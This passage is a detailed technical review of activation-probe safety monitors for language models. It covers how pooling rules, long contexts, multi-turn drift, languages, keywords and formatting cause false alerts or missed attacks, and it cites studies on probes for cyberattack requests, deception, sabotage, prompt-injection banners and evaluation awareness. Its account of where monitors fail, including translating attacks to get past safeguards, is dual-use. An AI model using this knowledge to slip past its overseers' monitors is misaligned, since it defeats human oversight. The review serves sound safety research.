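This is still an average, so a long prompt can dilute the request's contribution. Suppose each token in the 50-token request gets 100 times the weight of a code token. The request then has 99% of the weight in a 100-token prompt, but only about 0.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

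MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed to avoid this dilution, drops the weights and takes the highest value for each head separately:

Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

where h runs over the heads. Different heads can take their maxima from different tokens, so a long document can build up a high total from passages that have nothing to do with one another.

The rolling-window rule, one of the six that McKenzie and colleagues compared, keeps the highest average over any T consecutive tokens:

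maxᵢ (1/T) · (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊T₋₁)

Kramár and colleagues combined this with attention. For each window of ten tokens, ending at token t, one head computes

v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼ·(v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)

where both sums cover only those ten tokens, and the probe keeps the highest v̄ₜ. Code outside the window can't dilute a request inside it, and a stray token has to outweigh its nine neighbours. A long prompt still contains hundreds of thousands of windows, so chances still accumulate, but adjacent windows share nine of their ten tokens and tend to cross together.

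Tests that report only AUROC can make the plain maximum look safer than it is. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared pooling rules for detecting hallucinations (false statements in a model's answers). On Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's AUROC was 8.1 points higher than the mean's with a 256-token limit on answers, and 12.1 points higher with a 1,024-token limit. The larger gap at 1,024 tokens fits the account of dilution above, although the prompts and the share of false answers also differed between the two settings. But accurate and false answers had the same length limit within each setting, so if length alone raised the maximum equally for both, AUROC would not show it.

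### Short training prompts, million-token test prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured how large these effects are on a production model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read one layer, halfway through the model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training examples were almost all short prompts, with 41 multi-turn conversations and no long contexts. For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

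That validation set also contained only short prompts, some harmless and some attacks. It had no hard negatives, which are harmless examples chosen because they resemble attacks, so only two of the researchers' three error weights could affect the threshold: 50 for false positives on everyday traffic and 5 for missed attacks. Lowering the threshold enough to add one percentage point of false positives was therefore worthwhile only if it reduced missed attacks by more than ten percentage points.

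The long test set consisted of 812 harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The researchers built them by taking ordinary coding requests from the short test set, having Gemini recall related public code repositories, and putting that code before or after each request. They built the long attacks similarly, from harmful requests. Because the long harmless prompts reuse requests from the short set, most of the difference between the first two columns below should come from the added code.

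| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window with attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
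| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The mean and attention probes have the lowest false-positive rates on long prompts, but they are nearly useless there because they flag almost nothing, harmful or harmless. The paper's text says the attention probe overtriggers on long contexts, but in its results the probe flagged none of the 812 harmless prompts and missed 88% of attacks. The results are more reliable than the text, and they match the formula's prediction.

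The moving-average probe's false positive rate rises with prompt length, but much less than it would if each added stretch of text carried an independent chance of error. If the short prompts averaged 1,000 tokens, the long ones would contain 900 times as much text. With 900 independent chances of 1% each, the probe would flag almost every long prompt. The measured 13.6% corresponds to only about 14 such chances. So most of the added code created no new chance of a false positive, presumably because it was repetitive or scored well below the threshold.

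By the same calculation, the 20-head MultiMax probe behaved as if it had about 150 independent chances. Summing over heads probably makes this worse. In a simple model with independent, standard normal token scores, the highest of 1,000 scores averages about 3.2 and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. The average therefore rises by 1.6 for one head and by 32 for the sum of 20 heads, while the random variation in the sum grows much more slowly. A threshold well above the scores of short harmless prompts can then be below the scores of nearly all long ones. The heads of a real probe are neither independent nor equal, so the model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

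Raising the threshold helps, but it doesn't make the designs equivalent. Reducing the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 mostly led to higher thresholds. With the lower weight, the moving average flagged 4.2% of harmless long prompts and missed 4.8% of long attacks, while the 20-head MultiMax probe still flagged 23.4% of the harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe did better than the moving average on both measures even at its original threshold, flagging 1.2% of harmless long prompts and missing 3.0% of long attacks. On short prompts, the lower weight increased the moving average's missed attacks from 11% to 18%.

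Under the stricter setting, one probe's false-positive rate on long prompts rose from 6.5% to 19.3%. The researchers had trained this probe with a 20-head rolling window and switched it to the MultiMax rule in use. The new weights probably led them to pick a different one of the 100 trained versions. Versions that perform similarly on short validation prompts can behave very differently on long ones, and the researchers couldn't distinguish them using the validation set.

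Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem either. Kramár and colleagues tested similar designs on public datasets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, using training and test examples of the same kind. The attention, rolling-window and MultiMax variants all had a median AUROC between 0.97 and 0.98. A developer who compared them this way would see little difference and might well pick one that flags a large share of long prompts.

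Training on long prompts solves most of the problem, as the attention probe's results show, but it made training 22 times as resource-intensive, mainly because so much data had to be moved. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the activations of a single 900,000-token prompt take up over 7 gigabytes at one layer. The researchers could not fit the whole set of activations in their chips' memory and had to keep swapping parts of it in and out. The rolling-window probe came close to the same accuracy on long prompts without being trained on them, and the researchers selected it for further experiments.

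They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search produced a variant of MultiMax that uses both the highest and the lowest values in the text. This probe flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts and missed 4.8% of long attacks. But the search had used some long prompts to compare designs, so this is a less demanding test of whether a probe built on short prompts works on long ones.

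Small differences between the best probes are weak evidence that one is better than another. The rolling-window probe's 1.2% is 10 prompts out of 812, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 2.3%. For the probes trained on short data, the percentages of missed attacks are all multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 long attacks. The gap between 1.7% and 3.0% would then be three attacks.

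All the long harmless prompts were close to the maximum length and consisted mostly of code, so they provide little evidence about how a monitor would handle a 20,000-token contract or half a novel. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception and sabotage, includes test examples in that middle range. Its long-context examples run from 5,493 to 190,011 tokens, with a median of 54,354. Some ask a factual question about a long excerpt from a novel, and others join several unrelated conversations together. The set has 441 examples for each combination of an honest or deceptive instruction with an honest or deceptive answer. This balance stops a probe from treating length as a sign of deception, which could easily happen if most of the long training examples were deceptive.

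### Harmless conversations about security

In a multi-turn attack, the user starts with innocent questions and gradually reveals a harmful aim. To test for false positives, Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that discuss cybersecurity in the same way but never turn malicious. For comparison, the table below includes their harmless single-turn security questions, such as the one about the Equifax breach.

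| Monitor | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.4% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Moving average | 16.8% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Rolling window with attention | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 14.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The moving average's jump from 16.8% to 75.4% is about what repeated chances to cross the threshold would produce. If each security question had an independent 16.8% chance of crossing it, a conversation with eight of them would have a 77% chance of an alert. The conversations also differ from the single questions in other ways, so the match doesn't prove that accumulation is the cause. At the stricter threshold, the moving average still flagged 67.2% of the conversations, so most of them scored well above the looser one.

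Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged a fifth of the conversations even though it reads the text itself and can follow an argument from one message to the next. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in the material, which the researchers designed to look like an attack, and would affect any monitor. (Flash also costs far too much to run on all traffic, which is one reason the researchers tried it as a second stage behind a probe.)

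Every rate for the harmless conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably included only 61 of them. The rolling-window probe would then have flagged 7 and Flash 12, a difference too small to show that either is better. The moving average would have flagged 46, which is clearly worse than both.

These figures are even less informative about ordinary chat. The conversations are synthetic, they all concern security, and the researchers wrote them to be hard. The study has no comparable set of long, harmless conversations about recipes, homework or travel, so it can't provide a false-positive rate for multi-turn traffic in general. It can show which monitors perform poorly when a sensitive subject recurs, and which users would be flagged, namely students, system administrators and security professionals.

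An operator who knows how common such conversations are can estimate how much they add to the overall false-positive rate. If they made up 1% of harmless conversations, they would add about 0.75 percentage points for the moving average and about 0.11 points for the rolling-window probe. To get the total, the operator would have to measure the false-positive rate on the other 99% separately.

If one flagged turn is enough to flag a conversation, false positives accumulate even when the monitor scores each turn separately. With a 1% false-positive rate per turn and independent turns, a harmless conversation of 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one alert. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) aim for a monitor that protects private data and, ideally, never flags a harmless conversation at any turn. Whether to raise alarms per turn or per conversation depends on what the operator does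 with an alert.

### How activations change as a context grows

A token's activation depends on everything before it, so the scores of harmless tokens can change as a context grows. The calculations so far assume that these scores have the same range wherever the tokens appear.

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, studied how different kinds of prompt change Gemma 2 2B's activations while it sorts online comments into categories. As a control, they added meaningless padding as long as their real prompts. The padding alone changed the activations, made probes transfer less well, and lowered the model's performance on the task.

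In the early layers, most of the movement was the same for every comment. In later layers, the movement left after subtracting this common part was large and varied, and it pointed in many directions. A new threshold can cancel the effect of movement common to all inputs, but it can only partly make up for movement that differs from input to input, which can spread the scores out or change their order. Aleksandrov and colleagues used one small model and one task and did not measure false-positive rates, so their result shows that length alone can disturb a probe, but not how often it would cause a false alert.

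The subject of a conversation seems to affect activations more than the number of turns does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in activations that separates a model's usual assistant manner from other characters it can play, such as a ghost or a bard. They had three other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Activations stayed close to the assistant end throughout coding and writing help. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though the users didn't try to break the model's rules.

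The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position along this axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the conversation was before. If so, a monitor affected by this kind of drift could recover as soon as the user changes the subject. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because someone who has just sent a message about grief has probably been talking about grief for a while, and the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

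A monitor may mistake harmless emotional conversations for harmful behaviour because the two lie in a similar direction. Lu and colleagues found that the further a model had moved from its usual manner, the more often it went along with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. A probe trained to predict harmful responses might therefore give some weight to this axis, and would then score therapy conversations higher than coding ones. Distance along the axis is a crude signal, because a model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon but gives fewer harmful answers. A threshold set on 15-turn coding sessions would account for the length of these conversations, but would not have been tested on emotional conversations or role-play.

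Some conversations even cause a probe to score false answers as more factual than true ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious, or talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On general science questions, the true answers kept the higher scores throughout. On questions about the subject of the conversation, the false answers scored higher within a few turns.

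The researchers had tried to prevent this by including training examples in which the user asks the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with each speaker. The scores changed much less after a model had written a science-fiction story on a similar theme, which suggests that playing a role matters more than the topic. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version.

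A monitor that raises an alert on false statements would make both kinds of error here, flagging true answers and passing false ones. Missed detections would probably be the larger problem, because the model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero after that conversation, leaving few true answers to flag by mistake. Resetting the threshold can't fix these errors, because the monitor's scores now rank true and false answers in reverse. A developer who checked the monitor by adding general knowledge questions to the end of long conversations would find nothing wrong. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, most of them deliberately strange, so it isn't clear how often this happens in everyday use.

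Some monitors use the change in activations between turns as a signal. Das and Fioretto argue that an attacker can extract private information through a series of questions that each look innocent, and that a probe applied to one prompt at a time will miss the pattern. Their system therefore tracks the cumulative drift of a conversation's activations towards a privacy violation, which they call activation velocity.

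Any such running total needs a threshold that depends on the number of turns. Suppose each harmless turn adds an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After five turns the total has a standard deviation of 2.2, so a threshold of 5.2 gives a 1% false-positive rate. After 20 turns the standard deviation is 4.5, and the same threshold flags 12% of harmless conversations, even without systematic drift. If harmless conversations on some subject also drift towards the monitored direction by an average of 0.1 per turn, the rate at 20 turns rises to about 24%.

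## Other languages, code, technical vocabulary and unusual formatting

Even a short, harmless prompt can set off a monitor because of its language, vocabulary or formatting. Writing in Telugu, mentioning a virus or laying out a question as a multiple-choice quiz changes the activations, and this changes the monitor's score if part of the change is along the direction of the probe's weights. The effect on the score depends largely on the training examples. If a language, word or layout was more common among the harmful examples than the harmless ones, the probe has probably learned to give it a high score.

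### How activations differ between languages

The language a model is reading is easy to identify from its activations. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), linear probes identified it with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 (of 32) onward in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), the difference between many pairs of languages is close to a single direction, so switching from one language to the other moves the activations of different sentences in roughly the same way. Related languages have overlapping directions.

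Researchers disagree about whether any layers are free of this signal. *LangFIR* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which the middle layers of English-centred models map text into a shared space of concepts and the later layers return to the particular language. A developer who accepts this account might put a monitor in the middle layers and expect it to work in any language. However, Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on over 200 languages and could recover the language throughout the model. Both accounts may be right, because a layer can represent meaning in a form common to many languages and still record the language along a separate direction.

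How a language change affects a linear probe's score depends on the direction of the activation shift relative to the probe's weights. A switch from English to Swahili may raise the average score of harmless prompts, lower it or barely change it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) removes this offset by measuring each language's harmful prompts against harmless prompts in the same language before comparing across languages. A monitor with one threshold for all languages does not correct for the offset.

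Training a probe only on English doesn't particularly reward it for giving weight to the language direction, so any offset is more or less accidental. The risk is greater if developers add translated attacks to the harmful examples but leave the harmless ones in English. Every Swahili example, for instance, would then be harmful, and the probe could lower its training error by treating Swahili as a sign of harm. Developers have good reason to include translated attacks, since translating a harmful request into a language with little training data was an early way around models' safeguards.

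An anomaly detector counts movement along the language direction as distance from normal, so it can flag text in another language even without such a mistake in its training data. This probably explains much of the trouble that Feng and colleagues' detector had with Swahili.

Some languages also need many more tokens than English. The program that splits text into tokens keeps most common English words whole but may break a Telugu word into many pieces. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, translated the same prompts into nine languages and counted how many tokens Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed for each word of the English original. Mandarin needed 1.07, Amharic 5.16 and Telugu 8.19.

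A prompt of 10,000 tokens in Mandarin would therefore take about 77,000 in Telugu. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a monitor that takes the maximum token score would flag 1% of such prompts in Mandarin and 7.4% in Telugu, even if the language had no effect on the scores. Smoothing over a fixed number of tokens is also less effective in Telugu. A 16-token window holds the equivalent of about 15 English words in Mandarin but only two in Telugu, so one alarming word can take up half of it.

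### What researchers have measured across languages

No one appears to have published false-positive rates for activation probes by language. Balani and Panda come closest, with AUROC figures for how well a probe trained on English ranks translated prompts. Their easy test compared plainly harmful requests with everyday instructions. Their hard test used XSTest, whose harmless questions share alarming words with harmful ones. For example, XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with the same question about a person.

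| Language | AUROC, easy version | AUROC, hard version | Implied false-positive rate at 80% detection, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.7% |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 4% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 10% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 38% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 39% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 73% |

The last column is a calculation and not a measurement. If harmful and harmless scores are both normal with the same standard deviation, and their means are g standard deviations apart, then

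AUROC = Φ(g/√2)

A threshold that catches 80% of harmful prompts lies 0.84 standard deviations below their mean, so it flags a fraction 1 − Φ(g − 0.84) of harmless prompts, where g is the gap between the two means in standard deviations. The calculation allows each language its own threshold, but even then a developer could not get both a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate on these questions in Telugu, because the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones reliably enough.

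The easy version of the test would not have revealed this at all. Balani and Panda use the contrast to question a study by Aziz and colleagues, who found that harm probes rank prompts almost as well in languages with little training data as in English, and concluded that the main problem was the placement of the threshold. Aziz and colleagues used clearly harmless prompts, so their probe could have ranked prompts well even if it couldn't handle harder ones.

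Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the drop. When Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations matched the originals about equally well. Yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 between the easy and hard versions in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens may play a part, but Hindi needs slightly more tokens per English word than Amharic and lost far less accuracy. Nine languages were too few to separate the possible causes. The pattern was similar in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B.

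The results for the better-served languages may be too favourable. The probe was trained on the English originals of the prompts used in the translated test, so it may have memorised some of them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) reduced this risk by holding out whole groups of XSTest prompts that shared the same alarming words. The probes' AUROC on four base models was then only 0.88 to 0.93, in English.

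He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that training a probe on several languages made little difference. Their English-only probe had an AUROC of 99.66% on other languages, compared with 99.74% for a probe trained on the same number of multilingual examples. But the harmless examples were ordinary chats, as in the easy version of Balani and Panda's test, and AUROC would not show an offset in the probe's scores common to all text in a language.

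### An analogy from classifiers that read text

Researchers have measured false-positive rates by language for classifiers that read the text directly. These results show how much a fixed decision rule's error rate can change with language, but not how much an activation probe's would.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari et al., 2025) tested three models on 170 legitimate emails and 9 phishing emails, in English and in translation. Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% across Bangla (the highest, at 30.6%), Chinese and Hindi. Grok-3's rose from 24.1% to 43.3%, and GPT-4o's from 10.0% to only 13.7%. Claude missed one of the nine phishing emails in English and none in translation, which suggests that it was more likely to label any email as phishing when the email was translated.

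The translations may partly explain the false positives. One of the study's prompts instructed the models to look for grammatical and stylistic irregularities, and a translated email may well contain some. Legitimate emails written in Bangla by native speakers might therefore have been wrongly flagged less often.

In one study, translating messages into Ukrainian did not raise the false positive rate. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial moderation service on synthetic messages about fraud, bullying and similar harms. A software company commissioned the study. The service flagged 4.3% of harmless messages written in Ukrainian, 1.3% of those written in English, and 0.8% of those translated from English into Ukrainian. If Ukrainian itself caused false positives, the translations should have had a high rate too.

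All seven false positives on original Ukrainian came from test messages made by editing a harmful message just enough to make it harmless. The service flagged 7 of 36 such messages in original Ukrainian, 3 of 111 in English and none of 12 in translation. It also flagged six other harmless messages in English.

The edited Ukrainian messages were probably harder to classify, or some may have kept a trace of the original harm. An AI judge had already found such traces in 38 of the 71 edited messages that Google's Gemini wrote for a first version of the test, and Tuzhykov had to regenerate them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the confidence intervals for the three groups overlap. If the service's true flag rate for such messages were 7 in 36, it would still flag none of 12 about 7% of the time.

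A low false-positive rate in a language can also be a bad sign. A monitor that gives every Amharic prompt a low score will never bother a harmless Amharic speaker, but it will never catch a harmful request in Amharic either. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when researchers report only false positives. (Two of the three work for the company whose service Tuzhykov tested.)

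### How a probe learns keywords

Technical vocabulary can cause false positives even in English. Developers usually label whole conversations as harmful or harmless, and the probe learns which tokens matter during training. Suppose 300 harmful training conversations mention Ebola and only three harmless ones do. Giving "Ebola" a high score reduces the error on 300 examples and increases it on three, so training will raise the score. The probe may then flag a nursing student's question about how Ebola spreads.

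Code can also trigger false positives, because programmers routinely refer to killing child processes, executing scripts and injecting dependencies. A probe trained on few harmless examples of these words in code may score them as it would score them in a threat.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) suggests that many harm probes work largely this way. Simple classifiers that count short sequences of words did about as well as the probes. The probes did much worse on datasets from which the researchers had removed the harmful meaning, and they relied heavily on trigger words and instructional phrasing.

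Tsatsos's results are similar but less negative. On XSTest, where both classes contain alarming words, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from other sources, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. The probes therefore detected something beyond the words, but how much they detected depended on the test.

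Tsatsos also measured how often the probes flagged each kind of prompt at their default threshold, an estimated 50% chance of harm. The probes flagged at most 3% of 500 everyday instructions, 29% to 42% of 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and 59% to 81% of 655 harmful prompts. A developer who tested only on everyday instructions would not learn that the probes flag about a third of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Some of these flags may be justified, since the "harmless" labels came from the benchmark's own moderation and not from an independent check.

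The gap between everyday text and other harmless text also appears when developers choose a threshold deliberately. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a threshold meant to block 1% of a general set of instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A probe on an early layer separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. It had mostly learned to detect topics. The probe on a middle layer detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792.

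Harmful and harmless prompts that match more closely are a harder test for a probe. Balani and Panda cite work by Schwarz in which a probe's AUROC was above 0.99 when the prompts came from unrelated sources, but fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on pairs with the same topic and similar wording.

### Training on several suspicious passages instead of one

He et al. argue that adding harmless technical text to the training data isn't enough to fix false positives. Cunningham et al. had already trained on a substantial amount of harmless text from the relevant fields, but false positives persisted. He et al. partly attribute the problem to how the probe combines its token scores during training, and they changed that rule.

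Their method starts from the one used by Cunningham and colleagues. At each token, the probe averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)

The earlier training rule calculates a separate error for each of these windows and weights it in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ). A window with a score of 5 therefore has about 148 times the weight of one with a score of 0. Training concentrates on the few highest-scoring windows, which often contain a conspicuous word.

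He and colleagues instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows in a conversation and compute the training error from that average alone. To keep the error low, the monitor has to give high scores across eight windows of a harmful conversation, and low scores on average to the eight most suspicious windows of a harmless one.

This requirement doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and the published formula allows the probe to choose neighbours. One token with a score of 32 adds 2 to every window that contains it, so it can raise all eight by itself. But eight neighbouring windows cover 23 tokens, so training adjusts scores over a slightly longer passage than it would with a single window. It adjusts the scores of the middle nine tokens equally and those of the rest by less, down to an eighth as much at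 either end. Training over the longer passage may make the probe rely a little less on any one word.

The researchers also added a penalty for uneven scores:

V = Σ pₜ · (z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ, with pₜ = 1/(1 + exp(−z̄ₜ/2))

where μ is the average window score with the same weights pₜ. The weights are larger for higher-scoring windows. If a harmless conversation has 90 windows at −4 and ten at 4, V is about 15.8. If every window scores −3, V is 0. Training adds 0.01 × V to the error, which discourages the probe from jumping at "anthrax" in an otherwise unremarkable biology lesson.

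The penalty applies only to harmless conversations. A harmful one may contain a request at the start and a follow-up much later, with ordinary text between them, so its scores should be uneven. When the researchers applied the penalty to harmful conversations too, the results were generally worse.

All of this happens in training. In use, the probe keeps a running average of the window scores, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest. It updates this average at every token, so it can raise an alert before the model finishes its answer.

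### What the new training rule achieved

He et al. tested the method on three models and three subjects. For biology, they used two datasets. One combined 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless chats from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. The other, Bio-Conv, contained only conversations about biology, some of which broke the rules. For chemistry, they compared 895 attacks with 3,127 harmless questions from exams, chemistry datasets and WildChat. For high-stakes conversations in general, they used six public test sets that McKenzie et al. had introduced.

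At a 1% false-positive rate, the new rule caught 35.55% more harmful conversations than a strong earlier probe. If the earlier probe caught 40% of them, for example, the new rule would catch 54%. The AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, another example of how AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold.

The researchers therefore also used log-space AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the low end. On the biology tests with Llama, the earlier rule scored 65.35%. Adding the penalty alone raised this to 68.99%, averaging eight windows alone raised it to 78.83%, and doing both raised it to 82.15%. Most of the gain came from the averaging. The full method gained less than three points on the chemistry tests for each of the three models, and about one point or less on the general high-stakes tests.

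The headline figure of 35.55% is a gain in detection at a fixed 1% false positive rate, which the researchers obtained by setting the threshold on the harmless examples in each test set. An operator could trade some of that gain for fewer false positives by raising the threshold, but the study does not measure how many fewer. It also doesn't show how a threshold set on everyday chats would perform on text from a biology class. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers compared settings such as the number of windows on the test sets.

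The chemistry results show which harmless text is hardest to distinguish from an attack. The table gives log-space AUROC on Llama. The attacks are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the harmless text.

| Harmless text | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| School and college science questions (MMLU) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Chemistry texts (ChemPile) | 95.4% | 94.5% |
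| Real users' chats, other subjects | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| Real users' chats about chemistry | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The probe makes almost no errors on exam questions, even though they contain plenty of chemical vocabulary. It does much worse on real users' chemistry questions, and worse on these than on similar users' questions about other topics. A developer who tested a monitor on textbook questions would be far too confident about how it would handle questions from working chemists.

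Scores also dropped on conversations about biology. On Llama, the new rule scored 96.00% when the harmless examples were general chats but 68.29% when they came from Bio-Conv. The rolling-window probe with attention fell from 93.41% to 19.58%. It had been one of the best designs on Gemini's long prompts, so a design that handles long stretches of code well can evidently do badly on conversations about biology.

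To test the effect of keywords directly, He and colleagues took 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model put each one into harmless requests such as crossword clues, typo corrections, translations and code comments. They kept 448 prompts that a second model rated clearly innocent. Every method, including a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests, so the problem isn't limited to small probes. The new rule beat the earlier one by 1.5 AUROC points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B.

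One of these prompts came from a novelist asking whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obvious a name for a fictional disease. The earlier probe flagged it, but the new one did not. Most of the probes, old and new, still flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. These conversations are about infection throughout, so every window looks suspicious and averaging the windows doesn't help. The researchers expect the same problem with long professional conversations full of technical terms.

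Code comments were one of the twelve kinds of request, and the study gives no separate result for them. The tests on Gemini's long prompts involved far more code, but length and code changed together, so the tests can't isolate the effect of code.

### Formatting and the appearance of a test

Formatting can affect a probe through the same kind of accidental correlation in the training data. Balani and Panda found that prompt length alone separated their easy harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.688, but only 0.534 on XSTest. A probe trained on the easy prompts could therefore learn to treat length as evidence of harm.

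Unusual layout does not always have much effect. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that detects malicious instructions on the screen of an AI agent using a computer. The probe distinguished screens with attack banners from clean screens with an AUC of 0.998. For screens with harmless banners in the same positions, the AUC against clean screens was 0.537, barely above chance. However, the harmless banners contained less text and read less like instructions, so the probe might still react to a harmless banner that had more text or told the user to do something.

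The clearest evidence of a layout effect comes from probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' chats. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed form, with lettered options or a short word problem, so a probe can do this by layout, without detecting whether the model is being tested.

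In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose. Devbunova first trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 everyday requests of matching length. A language model then rewrote suitable everyday requests as benchmark questions, without saying that they were a test. For benchmark prompts that look like ordinary conversation, Devbunova used the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark. Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt.

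| Prompts | Called a test by the usual probe | Called a test by the probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark openings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe misclassified almost all examples of both new combinations. Testing it only on everyday requests, which it classified perfectly, would not have revealed that rewriting them could raise the false-positive rate to 94.5%. The results were similar at the other layers.

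Further rewrites showed that layout was the main influence. Making everyday requests formal and academic without changing their layout had almost no effect. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share that the probe classified as tests from between 55% and 70% to about 94%. The two layouts may have been especially easy for the probe to distinguish because it reads the last token, which falls at the end of the final option in a multiple-choice question and may be a question mark in a chat.

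Devbunova tested only one model and only linear probes, so other models or more complex probes might behave differently. The second probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise each source rather than the purpose behind it. The dialogue openings are also only a rough stand-in for a casually worded test. The second probe's 7.2% false-positive rate shows that training on reformatted prompts can remove most of this error, but it doesn't show that the probe detects evaluation.

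Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had reached a more favourable conclusion with different training data. They trained their probe on pairs of short exchanges in which the model is asked whether it is being tested and answers yes or no. Layout is almost identical within each pair, so the probe had little opportunity to learn it. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction.

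These baselines rule out the simplest explanations but not layout as a whole, because neither length nor a character count can detect a question followed by four options. The researchers also chose the probe's layer by its AUROC on the same dataset, so 0.816 is somewhat optimistic. They noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe misclassified real users' maths questions as tests when these resembled benchmark problems. Both studies therefore suggest that everyday requests can cause false positives when they look like benchmark questions, though only Devbunova measured how often this happens.

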